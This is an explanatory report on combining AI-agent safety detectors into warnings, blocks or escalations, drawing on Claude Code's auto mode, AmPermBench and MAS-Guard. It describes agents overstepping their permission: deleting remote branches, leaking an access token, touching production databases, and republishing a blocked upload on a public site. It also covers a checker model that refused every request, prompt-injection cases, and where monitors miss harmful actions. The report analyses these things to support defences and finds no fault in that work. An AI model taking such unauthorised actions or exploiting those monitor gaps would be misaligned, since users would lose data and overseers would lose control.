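# Choosing between warning, blocking and escalating when AI safety detectors disagree

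## Detectors, thresholds and the possible responses

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to do things like run commands, send messages and edit files, and responds to the results. Companies that deploy agents usually surround them with detectors, which are automated checks for unsafe content or actions. A detector can be a hand-written rule, a trained classifier, a probe on a model's internal activity, or a second language model instructed to look for unsafe behavior. All detectors make mistakes, and they often disagree about the same piece of work. The surrounding system must still either let the action run with a warning, block it, or escalate it, which means holding it until a person decides.

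*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering article about automated permission checks for its coding agent, describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a code project, and it can be stored locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies, and Anthropic classifies the deletion as irreversible.

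### Where the detectors sit

Detectors can run at several points between the user's request and the agent's final report. The first can examine the user's message before the model does. The agent then runs a command to list the branches, and the list comes back as a tool result and enters the agent's context, the material the model uses to work out its next step. A detector at this point typically looks for prompt injection, which means instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, a web page or some other tool result to redirect the agent. Next, the agent proposes the delete command. A detector that checks the command before it runs is the last one that can save the branches. After the deletion, the server's confirmation comes back as another tool result, and a final detector can check the agent's report to the user.

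According to its documentation, Microsoft's Foundry platform supports four such points for agents: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, an open format for writing agent policies, has eight, adding checks at the start and end of a session and before and after each model call. If an operator switches on controls only for input and output, Foundry doesn't scan the agent's tool calls, and in the branch example the tool call does the damage. The request sounds harmless, and the report that the old branches are gone probably would too.

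### Scores, thresholds and base rates

Many detectors produce a score, a number that is higher when something looks more suspicious. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the score reaches it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) defines a flag this way. If the delete command scores 0.7, the detector raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8.

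The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. A detector that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless, because it also flags every harmless case.

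The probability that an alarm is real depends not only on the detector's false alarm rate and miss rate but also on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
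| All actions | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The detector catches nine harmful actions in ten, and yet only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are true, about one in 56. Statisticians call this share the precision. With base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f, it is

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

which here gives 0.0009 / 0.05085, or 1.8%. Better detection hardly helps. A detector that missed nothing would raise 100 true alarms among 5,095, still under 2%. The false alarms come from the 99,900 harmless actions, so that is where the improvement has to come from: for half the alarms to be true, at the same miss rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

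The same arithmetic makes a detector look more precise in tests than in use when harmful actions are more common in the test set. If half the test actions are harmful, the unchanged detector raises 45,000 true alarms and 2,500 false ones per 100,000 actions, a precision of 95%.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. His second example is a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, with two intrusions touching ten records each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 records for two thirds of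 its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson said his inputs were assumptions, but later measurement points the same way. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a study of one large organisation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Axelsson expected security officers who faced so many false alarms to learn to ignore the alarms altogether, which is now called alert fatigue.

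A rate also depends on the unit being counted. Axelsson counts log records, Anthropic counts single actions, and Abbasi and colleagues count whole sessions. A low false alarm rate per action can still make false alarms likely over a long run. At 5% per action, an agent that takes 20 harmless actions in a row has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

Of the 94,915 actions in the table that raise no alarm, only ten are harmful, or roughly one in 9,500. An alarm from this detector is weak evidence of harm, but it still raises the probability about eighteenfold. That may justify a response that takes little effort, such as a second look, but perhaps not one that takes much more.

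### Warn, block, escalate

Three questions separate the responses: whether the action runs, who learns of the alarm, and who decides.

| Response | Does the action run? | Who learns of it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Yes | The agent, the user or a monitoring team | The system lets the action through; the reader of the warning may react |
| Block | No | Usually the agent, sometimes the user | The detector and the policy behind it |
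| Escalate | Only after approval | The person who reviews it | That person |

The Agent Control Specification turns these responses into verdicts that a policy returns to the host, the program that runs the agent. After "warn", the host may proceed while it records or displays a warning. After "deny", it must block the action. After "escalate", it must send the action to an approval channel, or block it if no channel exists. A "transform" verdict replaces the content with an altered version, such as one without personal data.

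Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* reserves escalation for cases that need human approval, although an approval channel could in principle be more software. The narrower sense is more useful because a slower automated check, which this report calls a second-stage check, has its own error rates and belongs with the detectors.

Blocking an action doesn't have to end the task. In auto mode, Anthropic's permission system, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and can look for a safer route. In the branches example, it might delete only local ones. Escalation makes the agent wait for a decision. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, the program records an interruption in place of the tool call, saves the state of the run, and resumes from that state once the decision arrives. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the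 action if the review times out, which turns an unanswered escalation into a delayed block.

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which concerns assistants that answer questions about images, offers a principle for choosing between a warning and a hold. If the hazard is established, the assistant should help and warn, as when a user asks for the lift and the photograph shows flames and smoke. If a fact is missing, the assistant should verify it first, as when a user wants to use a fire extinguisher but the label showing its contents is illegible. By this test the branch deletion calls for a hold, because the assistant doesn't know whether the user meant the remote branches, and a warning would not settle that. The principle still leaves room for disagreement. When pairs of annotators working from written rules independently chose between allowing, warning, reviewing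 and refusing, they agreed in 85.5% of 27,819 cases.

"Warn" is the least precise of the three terms because it doesn't specify who receives the warning. In auto mode, a detector that finds a suspected injection adds a notice to the agent's own context. The agent receives the warning before it chooses its next step, but an attacker may be trying to redirect that same agent. A notice to the user reaches the one person who knows what "old branches" meant, if the user is at the screen. A monitoring team has more expertise but usually less time. In the setting that Abbasi and colleagues study, the detector scores each session after it has finished and sends flagged ones to an analyst, so a true alarm comes too late to prevent the hijacking, though it may help with recovering a deleted branch.

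Some products don't always let developers set a detector to annotate output without blocking it. Foundry allows this for a model's output, but for agents the only available action is to annotate and block.

### Why detectors disagree

Sometimes detectors disagree because they receive different inputs. In auto mode, the check on tool results receives the list of branches and does not flag it, because an ordinary list of branch names contains no injection. The check on actions receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but Anthropic strips out the tool results so that planted text cannot influence it. This check flags the delete command because it goes well beyond a vague request. Both verdicts are correct for the input each detector received. Microsoft made a related complaint when it announced its specification, saying that classifiers often receive only isolated text, without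 information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already handled.

Detectors can also apply different policies to the same input. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which introduces a family of safety classifiers, treats this as a central problem. The team added a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe for content on which reasonable policies differ, and operators can treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The report measures performance with F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of harmful cases caught, on a scale to 100. On Aegis, a test set with strict rules, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The same classifier can therefore look good or mediocre depending on the policy used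 to label the test set. Greater accuracy would not resolve this kind of disagreement, because someone still has to choose the policy.

Two detectors can also disagree about the same text under the same policy because one has a lower threshold, meaning it flags at a lower level of suspicion. Auto mode's action check comes close to this case. It runs in two stages with the same prompt except for the final instruction, which is to err towards blocking in the fast stage and to reason carefully in the slow one. The fast stage alone flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together flag 0.4%. The slow stage also has more room to think, so the difference in caution does not explain the whole gap. The Qwen Team trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one of each pair flagged more readily, and used their disagreements to decide which cases to label "controversial".

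*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer using retrieved documents, had three automated safety judges rate the same responses. Agreement was 0.66 for the closest pair of judges and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs, on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the judges rated the same responses, error and differences in policies and thresholds must account for most of the disagreement. Averaged over many responses, their ratings still showed broadly the same trends, which is enough for comparing models but doesn't help much in deciding how to respond to a single delete command.

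### Disagreement is not uncertainty

A detector is uncertain when its score is close to the threshold. Two detectors can disagree even when both scores are far from their thresholds. A common design escalates only mid-range scores, so it can miss these disagreements. For example, if a detector gave a harmful deletion a score of 0.03, this design would not show it to anyone.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, studied confident errors in question answering. They gave one model's answer to a second model and measured how improbable the answer was under the second model. In their example, one model confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the other assigns that answer a low probability. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious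 than a randomly chosen right one; guessing scores 0.5. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model's signal averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, however, some models' own uncertainty did better. The study tested factual answers rather than agent actions, so it supports the general point that a second model can help detect errors more than it supports any particular number for safety detectors.

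People also disagree, and a detector's confidence may be a poor guide to where they do. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compared a cheap commercial classifier with human ratings of 142,658 online comments, a sample weighted towards disputed ones. The classifier's confidence was no better than chance at finding the comments that divided the raters. It gave one sarcastic comment a 0.96 probability of being toxic, though only 30% of raters had called it toxic. But its confidence was the better guide to which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes if left uncorrected. An operator therefore needs different signals for sending contested cases to people and for avoiding serious mistakes.

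Averaging scores is therefore a risky way to handle a conflict. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 average to 0.5, as do two scores of 0.5. In the branch example, the low score would come from the check on tool results, which had only a list of names and no information about what the user had authorised. Including it in an average would nearly halve the delete command's score without adding evidence that the deletion was safe.

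## Claude Code's auto mode: warnings, blocks and a fallback to the user

Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026), a digest of product changes, lists auto mode as a research preview for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Auto mode gives each detector a fixed place and response rather than averaging their outputs. One detector can only warn, another can block, and the user is normally brought in only after a run of blocks.

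By default, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs commands or modifies files. Users approved 93% of these requests, which Anthropic attributes to approval fatigue, where people who have seen many routine requests start approving them without reading. Before auto mode, users could avoid the requests in two ways. A sandbox isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the machine, but users have to configure it for each new capability. A command-line flag turns the requests off and leaves the agent unchecked. Anthropic meant auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise use the flag.

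The branch deletion described earlier comes from Anthropic's internal incident log. In other entries, the agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to run migrations, which restructure stored data, on a production database. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager because the agent is working on the user's task but goes beyond what the user would approve. Dangerous actions could also come from honest mistakes, prompt injection or a model with its own goals. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

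### From tool result to verdict

| Check | What it examines | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Input probe | Tool results, before the agent receives them | A warning enters the agent's context |
| Fast stage | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The case goes to the slow stage |
| Slow stage | The same material | The action is blocked and the agent gets a reason |
| Block counter | The number of blocks so far | The user decides |
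| Return check on a subagent | The subagent's actions and report | A warning goes to the main agent |

When the probe flags content, the agent still receives it, along with a warning to treat it as suspect and go back to what the user asked for. If planted text redirects the agent anyway, the resulting command still has to pass a classifier that never received that text.

Most actions skip the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. So do file edits inside the project directory, on the reasoning that version control records them and a user can review them later. Narrow permissions that the user has already granted, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

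The classifier checks the rest: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project. Its prompt is a fixed template with three parts that users can change: a description of the systems they trust, a list of more than twenty things to block, and a list of exceptions. The template instructs the classifier to judge a command by what it would do, not how it is worded. The classifier must also treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction to fix it.

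The fast stage is instructed to err towards blocking and outputs only yes or no. If it raises no flag, the action runs. If it raises a flag, the slow stage can still allow the action. When the two stages disagree, the slow stage's decision stands. This is the opposite of MAS-Guard's strictest-verdict rule, which follows the most restrictive detector.

Anthropic removes both the tool results and the agent's own prose from the classifier's input. It removes the prose because the agent could otherwise offer a persuasive justification, such as that the user had implicitly approved the action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on the overeager cases. Supplying only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The chosen input also has a drawback. If the agent cancels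 "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the identifier came from a query or the agent made it up.

Anthropic's configuration guide sorts the classifier's rules by what can override them. A "soft deny" rule covers destructive actions such as force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. Listed exceptions can override it, and so can a user who asks for exactly that action, for example with "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". A "hard deny" rule applies whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, the sending of code, secrets or other private data to an outside destination. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who still wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

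Even a hard deny depends on a model's judgement. The classifier interprets rules written in ordinary sentences, so the block is unconditional only once the classifier has recognised the action as exfiltration. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells administrators to use the permission system's deny rules, which apply before the classifier evaluates the action.

### What happens after a block

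When auto mode blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer route but is instructed to respect the boundary. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reason the agent receives is usually just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user gets a notification and can approve the action for another attempt, but the agent doesn't have to wait for the user's decision. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

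This arrangement limits the disruption from false blocks, which Anthropic says usually require only a single retry. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for both stages together, a session with 200 harmless actions under review has a 55% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. If each false block ended the session, many long tasks would stop before they finished.

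After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. Users can't change these limits. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. In that case, a retry is likely to fail for the same reason, so false blocks don't occur at random. If they did, at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would almost never happen, and twenty would take about 5,000 harmless actions. The user can often supply the missing information, so it makes sense to ask them at this point.

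In March, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit, because there was no user to ask. Anthropic described the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. According to the current documentation, an unattended agent keeps working after an action is blocked. Auto mode still checks each action, but a series of refusals no longer ends the run automatically.

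Users can also set an "ask" rule, for example on commands that push code to a server, so that Claude Code asks for permission before the classifier runs. The classifier also treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block until the user withdraws it. A remark is weaker protection than a rule because Claude Code condenses long conversations and may drop the message that contained it.

The main agent can delegate part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's transcript, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the main agent requests would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the assignment with what the user asked for, and it can block the assignment. It then checks the subagent's actions in the usual way. When the subagent finishes, the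 classifier reviews its whole history of actions, in case something the subagent read redirected it.

This last check can only warn, so Claude Code delivers the subagent's report to the main agent with a security notice at the top. The subagent's actions have already run, so a block could not undo them, and discarding the report would leave the main agent without an account of what happened. The weakness is that the main agent is also an AI model and may not act on the warning correctly.

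### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration, many of them disguised.

| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic exfiltration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
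| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow stage examines only what the fast stage has flagged, so it can remove false alarms and add misses, but it cannot add false alarms or catch what the fast stage missed. On the real traffic, it cleared about 810 of 850 false alarms. It also released 39 exfiltration attempts that the fast stage had caught in the synthetic set, and five or six dangerous actions in the overeager set.

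If one action in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example, the fast stage alone would block 93 harmful actions and about 8,500 harmless ones out of 100,000, so 1% of its blocks would be correct. Both stages together would block 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones, so 17% of the blocks would be correct. Most blocks would still be mistakes, but an agent can handle 400 retries much more easily than 8,500.

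The 17% figure is rough because it corresponds to only nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of about 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic collected the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The exfiltration rate is more precise, at 4% to 7%, but it describes artificial attempts.

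In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier's reasoning correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. When one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier extended that approval to a new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

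This explains why a slower and more careful check can miss more. When the classifier is told to err towards blocking, it has little room to excuse an action. When it reasons about a long conversation, it has more chances to find something that resembles permission. The documentation now sets a stricter standard for consent. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch in a force-push, and the approval normally covers one action.

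Anthropic judged in March that auto mode greatly improves on running an agent without checks, but may be worse for someone who reviews every request carefully. It advised against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Hardening and the change of default

In a two-week project that Anthropic described in August 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks, including data exfiltration and threats to safety, into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed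 about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes the attacks that Apollo had shared, so it probably understates the true miss rate a little, but the gains on the unseen set show that Anthropic had not simply patched known examples. Anthropic reported no new false alarm rate with these figures, so it is unclear whether the improvement came with more false alarms. It also cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% for overeager actions.

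Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Repeats of one scenario are not independent, so 72 is the better sample size, and a result of zero in 72 is still compatible with success in about 4% of similar scenarios. Most of the protection came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average with auto mode off and no other safeguards. An automated reviewer made a visible difference in OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it and 5.83% with it.

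Anthropic cited these results in its case for making auto mode the default, along with an experiment in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command and a comparison of production sessions that favoured auto mode over manual approval. The change took effect on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the argument against constant permission requests but asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He said he preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

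Version 2.1.283 extended the default to terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, as Aleinikov noted in late September in *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default for individual and team subscribers. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data still start in manual mode. The classifier's default model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, and in many sessions the check now runs on Anthropic's servers as part of the agent's own model requests.

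Auto mode generally doesn't let an action proceed when a check that runs elsewhere returns no verdict. For example, if the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. Anthropic's changelog (2026) records two related changes in November. In some configurations, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the call when the server can't check it, instead of falling back on a built-in classifier. It also now notifies users when a subagent's tool call receives no verdict, which the main view didn't show before.

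### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on requests that leave it unclear how much the user has permitted. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks of four kinds: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The tasks vary in how specific the wording is, how many objects it could match, and whether the stakes are low or high. For each task, a reference answer lists the objects that the agent may change. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model checked each action against the reference answer, and a human who independently labelled 50 of the actions agreed with the model on 44.

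| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it did not check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%, far above Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues stress that the two figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden objects side by side.

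File edits inside the project made up 36.8% of the state changes. The agent used them when the expected command-line tool was unavailable, not to evade review. They could change the simulated services because the benchmark keeps the state of those services in files inside the project directory. On a real cluster, changing a local list of jobs would not cancel any. In an ordinary code project, such an edit would usually affect only source code, which version control can restore. The assumption behind the exemption is weaker for teams that control live infrastructure through project files, and the gap is real for them. The 36.8% probably reflects how the benchmark was built more than typical use.

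The 70.3% doesn't depend on those edits. When cleaning up branches, the agent used only ordinary version-control commands, so the classifier checked every one, yet it still missed 17 of 22 unsafe actions. Anthropic gives a branch deletion as an example of what auto mode would block. In high-stakes settings, the classifier was stricter but not much better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

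In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer products on the same 128 tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, comparing Claude Code with Codex and Qwen Code, the Qwen Team's coding agent. They labelled actions using executable reference answers instead of a model's judgement. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). These figures cover only actions that reached a checker, so the earlier 70.3% is the right comparison for Claude Code's 54%. The difference between those two rates could easily be due to chance, because the newer one is based on only 24 actions.

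Claude Code's checker also blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%), compared with 46% of the actions it should have stopped. The two rates did not differ significantly for any of the three products, so the checkers showed little sign of telling the two kinds of action apart on these tasks.

They often had no means of doing so. In one task, the user asks for stale files from a range of tickets to be deleted. The reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership, and the checker approved deleting a colleague's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. Ji and colleagues had described their reference answers as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt. If many of those limits were never in the prompts, a good part of the benchmark's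 miss rate is due to missing information. This doesn't fully excuse auto mode, because its own template treats whatever the user hasn't authorised as unauthorised.

To test the explanation, the researchers resubmitted the recorded actions with one sentence added to each request, such as that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a named owner and component.

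| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell at once, which moving a threshold can't achieve. Results vary considerably between repeated runs, but the gains are much larger than that variation. In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions under the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

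A stronger checking model did not have the same effect. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but this doesn't show that the checker was working. The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests in the slow stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions from prompt-injection tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

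More information about the objects didn't help by itself either. Yang and colleagues gave nine models a common checking procedure and found an average miss rate of 58%, which rose to 62% when they added tool outputs. Once the request stated the scope, the miss rate fell to 9% without tool outputs and 2% with them. The effect of tool outputs was clearest for cancelled jobs, where the command contains only an identifier and the owner's name appears in an earlier query result. With the scope stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds those outputs from the classifier to protect it from planted text. Withholding them increases misses, but the study didn't test planted text in the checker's input, so it can't show whether the protection is worth the additional misses.

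The added sentence also changed what the agents did. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. For Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

The researchers took their scope statements from the reference answers, so the statements were complete and correct. Real users would have to write them themselves or answer questions about scope, and partial or mistaken statements might help much less. Still, one question about scope at the start of a task could prevent errors that a check on every later action would miss. The principle from He and colleagues that an assistant should verify a missing fact before acting also supports asking. But auto mode currently encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many questions users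 would have to answer.

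## MAS-Guard: letting the strictest detector decide

When its two stages disagree, auto mode uses the slower stage's verdict. An application with many detectors needs a more general rule. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) proposes the strictest-verdict rule, under which the system applies the most restrictive response that any detector calls for.

Researchers at Oracle AI built MAS-Guard for applications in which several agents pass work to one another. In their example, an orchestrating agent takes a user's request, a database agent looks up the figures, and a notification agent emails a summary. An instruction planted in a database record could divert the email to an attacker, and no single agent has the full context.

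### Two layers of guards

Three local guards work inside an agent. Each is a set of instructions for a Gemma language model separate from the agent's own. One looks for prompt injection in the user's messages, and another looks for it in tool results. The third checks whether tool calls that could change something serve the user's task.

System guards check messages between agents against a charter, in which the application's owner describes each agent's role. Ordinary code checks whether the two agents may communicate, whether the message has an accepted format and whether it involves a forbidden capability. A language model checks the content for problems such as claims of authority that nobody granted. If an outside company runs an agent and MAS-Guard can't inspect that agent's internal steps, the agent gets only the system guards.

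Each guard returns a yes or no and a short reason. It doesn't choose the response. The configuration ties each kind of violation to one of these decisions:

| Decision | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allow | The event goes ahead |
| Reflection | The agent receives feedback and can correct its course |
| Confirmation | The event waits for the user's approval |
| Block | The action doesn't run, or the message doesn't arrive |

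Reflection warns the agent, and confirmation escalates to the user. In the experiments, MAS-Guard blocked when either injection guard reported a hit and required confirmation when the tool-call guard did. When guards call for different decisions, MAS-Guard applies the decision lower in the table.

A yes-or-no verdict has no score, so a marginal violation counts as much as an obvious one. A block from one guard also cancels another guard's request for confirmation, so the user is never asked, even when only the user knows the answer, as with the old branches.

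The rule also depends on the guards finishing in time. If they run past a deadline, which was 45 seconds in the experiments, MAS-Guard cancels the unfinished checks and lets the event through.

### A request that divided the guards

In one test, an attacker posing as the director of an e-learning programme expanded a quiz task about one student into a request for every student's raw records. The local guards allowed the request, and it passed the format and capability checks because it was well formed and used nothing forbidden. The content check returned a block verdict because the request exceeded the sender's authority. Under the strictest-verdict rule, that one verdict was enough to block the request, whereas a majority vote would have let it through.

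The same rule can stop legitimate work. In another test, an agent requested a document using only the data fields its task authorised. The content check wrongly flagged the agent for collecting too much and blocked the request, and no other guard could overrule the block.

Kachuee and colleagues prefer the rule because it is deterministic and doesn't need another model to settle conflicts. Both points are true and count against using a model that way, but they apply equally to a majority vote, so they don't justify being strict. The student records provide a better reason. The guards check for different things, so passing three checks is no evidence that a request would pass the fourth.

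The main objection is that adding a guard can raise the false alarm rate but never lower it, because the system responds whenever at least one guard finds a violation. For the same reason, an added guard can reduce the number of missed violations but never increase it. How quickly false alarms build up depends on how often the guards make mistakes about the same events.

Developers can compensate by making each guard more lenient. Kachuee and colleagues instructed the local guards to allow ambiguous cases, and tuned them on separate data with a 1% limit on false alarms. But lenient guards can miss harmful actions. The tool-call guard doesn't treat a missing confirmation as a violation, and its instructions leave out the details of the call under review. It might well accept deleting remote branches as a fair reading of "clean up old branches".

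### What the experiments measured

The researchers used six sets of test tasks, four with several agents and two with a single agent. The attacks included planted instructions, compromised agents, leaks of private data and attempts to waste a model's computing time. The tests included 6,615 attack cases and 1,850 harmless tasks, and the researchers repeated them with three models as the agent. Some test sets allow partial scores, so the results are averages rather than counts.

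| Agent model | Attack success, no guards | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Harmless-task success, no guards | Harmless-task success, MAS-Guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

All three models completed slightly fewer harmless tasks with the guards on, but each drop is smaller than the margin of error of about two percentage points. The researchers accepted any score above the lower end of the unguarded system's 95% confidence interval, which was 47.9% for GPT-5.6-Terra. This standard is lenient, because a smaller test would have had a wider interval and therefore a lower passing score. Even without guards, the models failed between 41% and 50% of the harmless tasks, and a false block on one of those doesn't lower the score.

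The safety gains are large, but much of the improvement came from cases that don't test the strictest-verdict rule. For GPT-5.6-Terra, more than half of it came from OverThink, a test set in which a retrieved document contains an unrelated puzzle that makes the model reason at length. Attack success on OverThink fell from 34.5% to zero. Only the local guards were active in that test, and the drop came from the one that checks tool results, so there were no conflicting verdicts to resolve.

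The researchers also switched groups of guards on and off. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the local guards alone cut attack success from 27.1% to 7.8%. Adding the content checks cut it to 5.1%, and adding the checks in ordinary code cut it to 4.8%. In one of the test sets, the content checks had unusually good information, because the charter for each case listed exactly which data the agents could share. Kachuee and colleagues gave no harmless-task results for these combinations, so it is unclear how each added guard affects harmless tasks. They also didn't compare the strictest-verdict rule with a vote or any other way of combining verdicts.

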